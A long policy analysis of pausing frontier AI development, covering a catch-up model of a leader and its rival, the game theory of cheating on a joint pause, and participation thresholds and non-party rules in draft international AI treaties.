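These measures are justified only if the researchers who leave could make much difference. Researchers who join a developer with too few chips can't train a frontier model by working harder, so even a hundred recruits might not bring the dangerous date any closer. Compute isn't enough on its own either. Abecassis and colleagues think that Meta, which had plenty of compute and data, struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers.

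Some important research needs very little hardware. Scher cites an analysis by a colleague, Peter Barnett, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The US limit on remote access allows about 750 per data centre. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster of eight chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team without a big cluster can invent methods without knowing which will help at the frontier.

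A recruit's existing knowledge can therefore be worth more to an outsider than future research, because a large developer has already run the tests. The hypothetical reckless developer needs 60 units of compute and uses 4 a month, so it reaches a dangerous capability in 15 months. If a new employee knows a method that reduces the requirement to 45 units, the developer gets there in a little over 11 months, almost four months sooner, with the same amount of training each month.

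### If AI does more of the research

The value of human researchers also depends on how much of their work AI can do. The leading laboratories report rapid progress, though all of these figures are their own. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make these ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set its research priorities, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help, according to Help Net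 Security.

Partial automation could make each expert more valuable. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work and people have to do the rest. If AI's part takes no human time and there are enough chips to run it, a team can complete

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as much as before. With half the work automated, each person accounts for twice as much research, and at 80%, for five times as much. An outsider with capable models and plenty of chips would therefore gain more from each recruit than it would today, although it would also need fewer of them. The laboratories' percentages can't simply replace *s*, since writing most of the code is different from doing most of the research.

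The formula no longer applies once AI research is fully automated, because people no longer limit its pace. Scher points out that AI research now needs both human experts and compute, but would then need only compute. Chips would matter more because they would have to run both the experiments and the AI systems that designed them. Monitoring AI systems would raise fewer civil-liberties objections than monitoring people, but a model is easy to copy and could be much harder to find than a person.

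A limit on new training would leave members with every model they had already built. If one of those models could do AI research, a non-member with enough chips could gain more from stealing its weights than from hiring several hundred of its developers. Scher doubts that company security could keep out a well-resourced state.

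## What happens if the leading country pauses and its rival does not

If the leading country stops training frontier models and its rival continues, the leader has until the rival catches up to decide whether to resume. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how long catching up would take and what would change if both countries stopped together.

The model begins when AI systems can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from the first point to the second. The follower starts six months behind and never slows down.

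### How long the follower takes

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month:

$$\text{follower's progress per month} = a + \delta G.$$

Here *a* is the follower's own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In the full model, *a* grows as the follower gets more compute and better AI systems to help with research, but the example below keeps *a* constant.

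Suppose the leader and the follower both advance 16.7 points a month, and the follower is 100 points, or six months, behind. The leader then pauses.

| Months after the leader stops | Gap left | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

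The follower closes half the gap in less than four months and needs another eight for the rest, because it has less and less left to copy. If diffusion supplies a share *s* of its progress when the leader stops, then

$$\text{catch-up time} = \text{lag} \times \frac{-\ln(1-s)}{s}.$$

If the leader pauses, the follower catches up in a time equal to its lag when there is no diffusion, and in twice that time when diffusion supplies 80% of its initial progress. In Gan's full calibration, diffusion supplies 81% of that progress, and the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lag.

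But the 12 months is an assumption in Gan's model. He took it and the lag from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), then calculated the 81% diffusion share they implied. The project, a forecasting group, estimates the American lead over China at four to eight months. It guesses that China would need about a year to catch a halted United States, because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and use American algorithms. Nobody has measured the diffusion share. With the same one-year guess, a four-month lead would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%.

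The result also depends on diffusion slowing as the gap closes. If the follower could copy the same amount every month, it would catch up in six months. If it stole the leader's best model, it could close most of the gap in a day.

There is some reason to think 12 months is too long. The calibrated follower does only about as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, but China has roughly a fifth of the American total by the UN panel's estimate of supercomputing power. In Gan's variant closest to that ratio, the follower is still six months behind but gets only 41% of its progress from diffusion, and it catches up in 7.6 months. If we count only the chips China owns, which King puts at under 5% of the American total, the model would give about 10 months or more.

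### How this resembles negative leakage

The follower in the example above has less to copy once the leader stops, so it advances 100 points in the next year instead of the 200 it would have advanced if the leader had continued. This isn't strictly negative leakage, because the follower does as much training as before but gets less out of it.

Ordinary leakage would work in the other direction, but Gan leaves it out. The follower's compute grows at the same rate whether or not the leader pauses, so the follower gets no cheaper chips or recruits from the pause. If these raised the follower's own research by a quarter, which would take about 56% more compute in the model, the follower in the example would catch up in 10.7 months instead of 12. Leakage on that scale would reduce the delay but leave most of it.

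A leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, which is 3.4 points a month in the example. In the full calibration, this requires the leader to devote only 0.86% of its compute to research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it devotes 0.5% to research and 25% to safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Near the minimum, though, the leader's lead is too small to give it time to react to the follower.

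### How a domestic limit can raise global risk

The AI Futures Project proposes several rules that the United States could adopt alone. One would make companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another would let companies use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. A third would cap each company's monthly risk of catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors.

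Gan simulates versions of all three while the follower keeps racing. In the table, any compute the leader doesn't use for research or safety goes to customers.

| What the leader does | Chance of a global catastrophe | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower | Chance if the danger continues after one country finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races (50% research, 5% safety) | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
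| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| 50% research, 25% safety | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| 5% research, 25% safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 0.85% research, 25% safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| 2.5% research, 5% safety | 57% | 24% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.85% research, 5% safety | 72% | 13% | 59% | 72% |
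| Caps its monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

The differences between rows matter more than the values themselves, because Gan set the model so that a leader racing with no rival has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, a number the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example".

Without a follower, the risk cap would reduce the leader's own chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models would reduce it to 68%. With a follower racing, both rules raise the global risk above the 80% of an unrestrained race. They slow the leader most near the end, when its models are most capable and the monthly risk is highest. The follower catches up then, so two very dangerous projects run at the same time. A fixed 5% research share spreads the delay over the whole period and does much better.

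This is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which considers a well-run risk cap the best of its options because it slows development late. Extra time is more useful then because more capable AI systems can help with safety research. But the project's version is more flexible than the simulated one. It would loosen the cap if China sped up, and the United States could start racing again if it was about to lose its lead.

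The results also depend heavily on what happens when one country finishes its project. The first three columns of percentages assume that this ends the danger everywhere, perhaps because the winner can defend the world against the other country's AI. Under that assumption, slowing the leader delays everyone's protection. The last column drops the assumption, and the risk cap and the rule on older models no longer make things worse than a race. But the 12-month pause loses nearly all its benefit, because the follower still finishes its own dangerous project.

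If only the leader pauses, the risk depends heavily on the follower's safety research. If the follower did as much as the leader normally does, the risk would be 62% instead of 94%. If it instead adopted half of what the leader learned about safety, the risk would be 47%. A leader that pauses alone therefore has a strong reason to publish its safety research for its rival to use.

### If both countries pause

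A 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe in Gan's model, hardly better than the 29% when only the leader pauses. The second country's participation is valuable mainly because the pause can then last longer. The chance falls to 7% with a 24-month pause and 2.3% with a 36-month one. (If the danger continues after one country finishes, even the 24-month pause leaves 79%.)

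A pause gets harder to maintain the longer it lasts, though. Compute keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project that starts in month 24 has 16 times as much compute as one that starts on the first day. The time it needs to catch up with the paused leader falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two, although neither country's known models have improved. Each government therefore has less time to discover cheating and respond.

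Gan adds a game to find out when this would end cooperation. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 1 if its rival finds out in time and starts racing too, and 3.2 otherwise. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time reaches about 32%, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

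As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep the chance at 32%. Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At the monitoring cost Gan chose, they reach that limit when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, in month 18.9.

| What changes in the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.9 |
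| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same amount of verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the game stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |

The example assumes a 36-month pause. After month 31.8, the pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up, so the game does not cover the months after that, and 31.8 is not the date on which the cheaper agreement would collapse. The other dates are not forecasts either, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration.

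In this model, the catch-up time falls only because compute grows, so an agreement that froze the number of chips as well as training would prevent the fall.

### What the game leaves out

A 32% chance of discovery can be enough to deter a rational government from cheating, but a government that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring on the first day, and the burden on each would be more than three times its gain from the agreement. An agreement that satisfies two rational governments could therefore be too weak for people who worry about a reckless government.

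The payoffs also make the game a prisoners' dilemma, as in Barrett's model. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. Gan's game is close to being a trust dilemma. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if one country advances alone. If it were above 34%, successful cheating would be worth less than complying, and monitoring would only have to reassure each side that the other had stopped.

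Higher risk can also weaken the agreement. The game uses an assumed 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the simulated race gives 80%. With the simulated risks, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so it couldn't credibly threaten to restart. The threat would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race survivable enough, and cooperation would then last until month 10.4.

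Cheating might not benefit the follower. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still finishes first, in month 39.6. In that case, cheating helps the follower only if the temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because the follower can use its better models against the leader before either finishes.

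### Plan A

Gan describes his result as a test that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, would have to pass. In that scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and both countries make their research transparent. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *Plan A* calls for all major powers to join the deal, so that development takes "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

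Plan A's five-year pause, which Gan doesn't simulate, is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in his main example. If compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold during the pause. The AI Futures Project recognises that idle compute could make development extremely fast if an agreement broke down, so Plan A includes what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

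Transparent research makes cheating easier to spot, but it also gives the follower the leader's methods and could narrow the gap between them. If two countries have equal capability and compute, one that starts a secret project takes the lead immediately. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is decisive, and never starts if a six-month lead is enough. To last five years, Plan A would need either a limit on chips or much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes.

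### How much delay a pause could buy

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would last until the next closest developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years". The AI Futures Project expects an American pause to gain about a year and an international agreement to gain years, potentially decades, though all of these estimates are judgements.

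MIRI's six months is close to the lag that researchers have measured between countries. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of AI capability, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

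These figures measure the time since a leading model first reached the follower's present score (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). They don't measure how long the follower would take to catch a leader that has stopped. In June 2026, for example, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index. A closed model had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model scored 60. The lag describes how quickly the leader got from 51 to 60, and the follower might take more or less time to do the same.

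Even if diffusion does not change, a follower with a four-month lag can take longer than four months to reach the leader's level. Epoch AI measured an 8-point gap for open models and found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because leading models improve in jumps, and one jump can put the leader well above the follower's score.

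Losing the leader's help would add to this. Gan's simplified formula, with the follower's own research held constant, gives these catch-up times:

| Share of progress from diffusion | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 9.7 months |
| 80% | 8.0 months | 14.1 months |
| 90% | 10.2 months | 17.9 months |

A seven-month lag is therefore compatible with almost any answer from seven months to a year and a half. The answer also depends on the diffusion share, which can't be inferred from the lag. Two followers with the same lag could be in very different positions if one does its own research and the other mostly copies.

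The measured lags are uncertain too. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models, which is almost twice as large on private tests. But newer models may have narrowed the gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's open model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. Moonshot chose those tests, but the model also ranked third on an independent index.

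Open models matter even more if the United States and China both pause, because developers in other countries could still download the last ones released. Third countries may not be far behind. Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral AI released in May 2025, scored about the same in Epoch AI's data as an American model from about seven months earlier, although its score is very uncertain. A seven-month lag would grow to the two years that MIRI expects only if diffusion supplied about 96% of such a developer's progress or the developer were short of chips. A chip shortage is more plausible, and the two pausing countries could help maintain it by refusing to sell or rent their chips.

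## What participation threshold an AI agreement could use

In Li Gan's model, a pause by both the United States and China reduces risk far more than a pause by one of them, mainly because a joint pause can last longer. A participation threshold could keep either country from pausing before the other does. The main AI treaty texts either have no threshold or have one that a few small states could meet.

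AI proposals often use "threshold" to mean the amount of compute above which a treaty would restrict training. This is separate from the number of states that must join.

### Entry clauses in existing texts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but doesn't limit AI training. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, once the convention has five ratifications, including three from the Council's member states, there is a three-month wait, and it takes effect on the first day of the following month.

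The Council of Europe's AI convention had 21 signatories and one ratification by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The European Union ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU isn't a Council member state, at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states, fifteen of which have signed. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay could bring the convention into force without any country that trains frontier models. Yet after two years no individual state has ratified it, so a low threshold doesn't guarantee that an agreement will take effect quickly.

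*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) sets an even lower threshold. This draft would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, starting 60 days after the second ratification. If only Fiji and Malta ratified, the ban would take effect without stopping any frontier training run. If the United States then joined, it would have to stop its training runs above the cap 30 days later, whether or not China joined.

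A state that regretted joining could withdraw only by citing "extraordinary events" that jeopardised its supreme interests, and would have to give six months' notice. MIRI estimates that the American lead would last about six months in a pause, so it could be gone before the withdrawal took effect. The ban would also begin before an international inspectorate existed, because Miotti's draft only commits the parties to negotiate one.

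Scholefield and colleagues propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in which the condition is risk. Governments would have to pause a model's development if their AI safety institutes judged it too dangerous. They include no entry clause, but they say an effective treaty would need both the United States and China.

A fuller draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The draft has 15 articles but no condition for entry into force. The omission matters because several duties depend on the date the treaty takes effect. For example, states would have 120 days from then to register their chip clusters. Any further training of a model that already existed on that date could use at most 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for new models.

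MIRI's report *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adapts this draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its closing articles, where treaties usually put an entry clause, cover revision and withdrawal but don't specify how many states, or which ones, must join before the agreement takes effect. The agreement could hardly work without the United States and China, since they would be the first members of the council that runs it, but it doesn't make their membership a condition for taking effect.

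### An example with compute shares

A treaty could take effect once its members hold a certain share of the world's AI compute. Suppose again that the United States has 75%, China 15% and all other countries 10%.

| Threshold | Smallest groups that could meet it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | The United States alone, or China with half of the rest | Nobody alone |
| 55% | The United States alone | The United States |
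| 80% | The United States with China, or with half of the rest | The United States |
| 88% | The United States and China | Either of them |
| 95% | The United States, China and half of the rest | Either of them, or other states with more than 5% between them |

Kyoto's 55% threshold would therefore not protect the United States, which would meet it alone. Adding a minimum number of states wouldn't help much, because the United States could reach that number with small countries. The United States and all other countries except China together have 85%, so only a threshold above 85% would require both powers to join. If the threshold were above 90%, the countries other than these two could also block the treaty by acting together.

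In general, if China's share is *c* and the share of all the other countries apart from the United States is *r*, a threshold *t* requires both powers without giving the others a veto when

$$1-c < t \le 1-r.$$

Such a threshold exists only if China has more compute than those other countries combined. It does in this example, but perhaps not in reality. Epoch AI's newer estimate is that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% elsewhere. All countries except China would then have 90%, while the United States and China together would have only 82%. Any threshold high enough to require China would therefore also let the other countries block the treaty.

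China's share also depends on what the treaty counts. By ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese companies can use about 14% of the world's AI compute, but more than a third of that is in data centres abroad. Counting chips by location would reduce China's share to about 9%. The 14% estimate is also uncertain, with a range of roughly 9% to 24%. At the bottom of that range, the treaty could reach an 88% threshold without China, and nobody could be sure whether that was the case before the treaty started.

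Negotiators could avoid later arguments by fixing each country's share in a table, as they did for Kyoto, but AI compute changes much faster than national emissions. If the United States and China doubled their compute in a year and other countries tripled theirs, China's share and the other countries' combined share would both be 14%, and the narrow range of useful thresholds would be gone.

Updating the shares creates a different problem. Outsiders could block the treaty by building data centres, so a measure meant to encourage restraint would give opponents a reason to build. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the states ready to join have 88 of the world's 100 units of compute. If outsiders add four units before the treaty starts, the joining states' share falls to 88 out of 104, or 84.6%, which is too low for the treaty to start.

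### What else a treaty could count

The simplest alternative is a named list that requires the United States and China to ratify. This deliberately lets either country block the treaty, since neither wants to stop training while the other continues. Whoever keeps the treaty's records only has to check two ratifications. A list of two also avoids most of the trouble the test ban has had with its 44 required states, and it should stay adequate unless a third country becomes able to train dangerous models before the treaty takes effect.

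The agreement could include a way to remove a holdout from the list, such as a vote by the states that have already ratified. This would prevent decades of waiting, but it would also weaken each listed state's reason to ratify, because that state could expect the others to go ahead without it. If the list named only two states, removing one would defeat the list's purpose.

A treaty could set its threshold by counting frontier developers, taking effect once it covers the home countries of most leading AI companies. Suppose there are ten such companies, of which six are American, three Chinese and one French. A threshold of eight would require both the United States and China to join, but not France. Counting companies gives China more weight than counting compute would, and arguably reflects its ability better.

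But such a list could be out of date within months. Moonshot, for example, came close to the frontier with a single release, Kimi K3. A company could also change the count by moving its headquarters, as Manus did, or by merging with another. Governments can test released models to see who is near the frontier, but the count would miss a secret state project, which may be the developer other states fear most.

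With a threshold based on share of chip production, who could block the treaty depends on which step of production it counts. If it counts manufacturing of advanced processors, almost any useful threshold would require Taiwan, which couldn't ratify a treaty open only to UN members. If it counts chip design, the United States would have a veto. China would have very little say, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2026 to be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei and Nvidia were the only producers, the threshold would have to be above 96% to require China's participation.

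Shares of chip production change slowly, because new factories take years to build, and they would be simple to check, because inspectors would have only a few factories to visit. The measure would suit a ban on selling chips to non-parties, which works only if the main suppliers have joined. It would be a poor trigger for a limit on AI training, because it doesn't count the chips that states already have.

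| Measure | Who could block | How quickly it goes out of date | Could states verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | The United States, and China at a high enough threshold | Within a year or two | Only roughly before inspections begin |
| Named list | Each listed state | Slowly, unless a new AI power appears | Yes |
| Count of developers | The United States, and China at a high enough number | Within months | Yes for released models, but not for secret projects |
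| Share of chip production | Taiwan or the United States, depending on the step | Over several years | Fairly well, with access to factories |
| Two-stage entry | Almost nobody for monitoring; the named rivals for limits | Depends on the condition for limits | Yes, and monitoring improves the data |

### Monitoring first, limits later

A treaty could set a low threshold for monitoring and a higher one for limits on AI training. Five states might be enough to start training inspectors and declaring data centres, while the ban on large training runs would take effect only once both the United States and China had joined.

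In an appendix, MIRI describes a similar sequence as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China begin with a joint declaration and start tracking chips. They then exchange confidential information every year about their most important AI systems, including data centre locations, and announce large training runs in advance. While they negotiate a limit, they test ways to check how chips are used. The limit applies only when the full agreement starts.

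A practical reason to find the chips first is how soon a cluster could reach an agreement's compute limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calculates this time for clusters of different sizes, using its limit of 10²⁴ operations, and sets deadlines for registering them.

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the limit at full speed | Deadline for registration |
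|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Most of the deadlines fall shortly before a cluster could finish a prohibited run, and real training would take longer because chips never work at full speed. But no inspectorate could find the largest clusters in a day starting from nothing. MIRI therefore wants governments to start monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect. In the 120 days allowed by the book website's draft, an unregistered cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could complete ten prohibited runs.

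Early monitoring would also provide the data needed to trigger limits based on compute share, if the parties wanted to do that. States would still have reasons to misreport their compute. One that wanted a veto could exaggerate it, and one planning to cheat could hide some. A trigger that names the United States and China avoids this problem, so it seems better even when good data exists.

The main danger is that governments could point to the monitoring as progress and indefinitely put off the limits, which are more expensive. Framework conventions, such as the UN climate convention, carry the same risk because they begin with general duties and leave the details to later agreements. Scholefield and colleagues report that José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend listing the later agreements at the outset, with a timetable for negotiating them. A timetable would put some pressure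 on governments, but it couldn't force a rival to ratify.

### Whether to start small

Supporters of a low threshold want to build institutions before they are needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, began in 1957, more than a decade before the nuclear non-proliferation treaty took effect, so the treaty could assign inspections to an existing agency. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that no comparable body exists for AI. MIRI adds that arms control has usually developed in stages, and that governments can take early steps now even though they aren't willing to accept the full agreement.

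Delaying limits would make them harder to enforce, however. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises governments against smaller steps that leave AI research running, because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". MIRI uses an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that rate, after two years of monitoring without limits, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about a ninth of that. Inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters, and the limit would have to fall by the same proportion to stop the same models.

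This is a stronger argument against slow negotiations than against a low threshold. A treaty with a high threshold could also spend years waiting to take effect, possibly without any monitoring. But monitoring can be set up before a treaty takes effect. The test-ban treaty's preparatory body built most of its monitoring network even though the treaty has never taken effect.

The case for a high threshold is that it protects members from restraining themselves alone. It would help even the largest states, which are already free to wait for their rivals to ratify first. Without a threshold, the United States and China would each wait for the other. If the treaty required both to ratify before it took effect, the US Senate could approve it in a year when the votes were available, and the United States would have no obligations until China joined.

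A high threshold can also prevent useful restraint. In one version of Gan's model, an American pause greatly lowers the chance of catastrophe even though China keeps racing. A treaty that required China's participation would never produce that pause if China refused to join. But the United States could still pause under its own laws, so the treaty wouldn't have to provide for it.

Setting separate thresholds for monitoring and limits would resolve much of the disagreement. A state gives up little by accepting monitoring, even if its rivals stay out, especially since satellites can already find the largest data centres. A limit on frontier training could end the United States' lead, so its government has good reason to insist that China accept the limit too.

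### Conditional promises by companies

Companies can also make their restraint conditional. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company promises for increasingly capable models. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

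This condition resembles a participation threshold because it protects the company from falling behind by pausing alone. But it depends on how far behind the competitors are, not on whether they also stop. Two companies can't both have a significant lead over each other, so if every developer adopted the same policy, at most one would pause. That company could also resume once its lead was no longer significant. If it led by six months and considered three months significant, its pause would end when the gap had halved.

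Leading developers could all bind themselves at once by each promising to stop if the others do. Each company would need a way to check on the others, though, and public tests cover only released models. An agreement between competitors to slow down might also break competition law unless a government approved it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this kind of coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match that commitment and agreed on the need to "pace the frontier".

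The companies had in effect chosen a two-stage approach, in which each accepts monitoring now but makes slowing down depend on the others. Getting them to slow down will be harder. A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported. Even if every American company agreed to slow down, Chinese developers would still be outside the agreement. An American company worried about them would have the same reason to keep training as its government has to stay out of a treaty without China.

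## How draft AI agreements deal with states that stay out

A participation threshold determines when an agreement takes effect, but members still need a policy towards states that haven't joined. Two proposals from late 2025 differ in which states join first. MIRI's draft starts with the United States and China and uses their power to bring in or restrain all other states. Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens start with middle powers, which have substantial economies but no prospect of winning an AI race, and try to pressure the two superpowers into joining. Two milder designs would let frontier training continue under regulation and restrict trade with countries that don't regulate it.

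### Starting with the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval in advance, and smaller ones need none. Both limits are low. Sixteen H100 chips can reach the lower one in about a week, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the upper one by mid-2025.

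Under Article I, each party must prevent the development of superintelligence on its own territory and assist, or at least not impede, other parties' "reasonable measures" against such development elsewhere. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, explains that this doesn't oblige parties to enforce the ban on non-parties. A party could therefore decline to join sanctions against a neighbouring non-party, but it couldn't help that neighbour evade them.

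The wording isn't settled either. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that inspired the draft, uses "shall" for these obligations, while MIRI's report uses the present tense. American negotiators had a "shall" changed in Paris, so they would probably notice the difference.

Article I also bars non-parties from owning or operating AI chips, or the factories that make them, if these could lead to superintelligence without supervision. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can't impose obligations on a state without its consent, so the ban doesn't bind states that haven't joined. Members can still refuse to supply those states, and Article VI sets out how.

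| Goods | Sales to another party | Sales to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, and tracked | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the United States and China both agree | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation and tracking |

The rule in the last row would affect much more than AI. Under the draft, a chip is advanced if it is made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. The 28-nanometre process entered production around 2011 and is now common in cars and household electronics. A state outside the coalition would need the coalition's permission to buy chips for much of its industry, even if it had no interest in frontier AI.

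Yet the draft leaves outsiders some access to computing. A company in a non-member state could rent chips in a member state for permitted uses, because inspectors would be watching those chips anyway. According to the report, members could end this access too, or stop outsiders from using AI models at all. In a separate post on non-parties, MIRI recommends banning imports of AI services developed outside the coalition, so that foreign companies can't undercut members' companies by spending less on safety. The draft has no such automatic ban, although members could impose one as a sanction.

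### What joining offers and what it costs

The main reward for joining is permission to buy chips and keep running existing models on them under supervision. MIRI also suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and giving poorer countries technical and financial support. Under the draft, the members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, pay the coalition's whole regular budget. This should help attract small countries, for which a share of the cost of monitoring outsiders could be a heavy burden.

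Those countries would have very little say, however. The Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus, without a vote by the other parties. Training runs between the two limits need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A French company could therefore need American and Chinese permission for a run that a few dozen chips could finish in a week. This would do little to reassure governments that already see AI safety as a way of keeping technology from them. In its report, MIRI allows for adding other powerful states to the council but prefers a small one, which could respond faster.

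Under the draft, leaving is harder than joining. A party can withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the same condition as in the test-ban treaty, and must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Afterwards it is treated like any other outsider. MIRI's report acknowledges that these terms go beyond the precedents it could readily find, and one of the drafters has said online that they have little confidence in the details.

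A small state surrounded by larger members might comply, but it is much harder to see who would remove three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power from the United States if its government decided to withdraw. The report mentions stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or data centres in third countries that could seize them. Either would make withdrawal less attractive, but would also require each government to give its main rival, or a country the rival might influence, control over much of its computing industry.

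The withdrawal rule could also discourage the states that matter most from joining. A country with no chips loses nothing by accepting the rule, but a country with many chips and its own factories would have to give them up if it joined and later left. If it stays out, it can keep them, provided nobody attacks it. China is in that position, and the agreement can't begin as intended without it.

### Starting without either superpower

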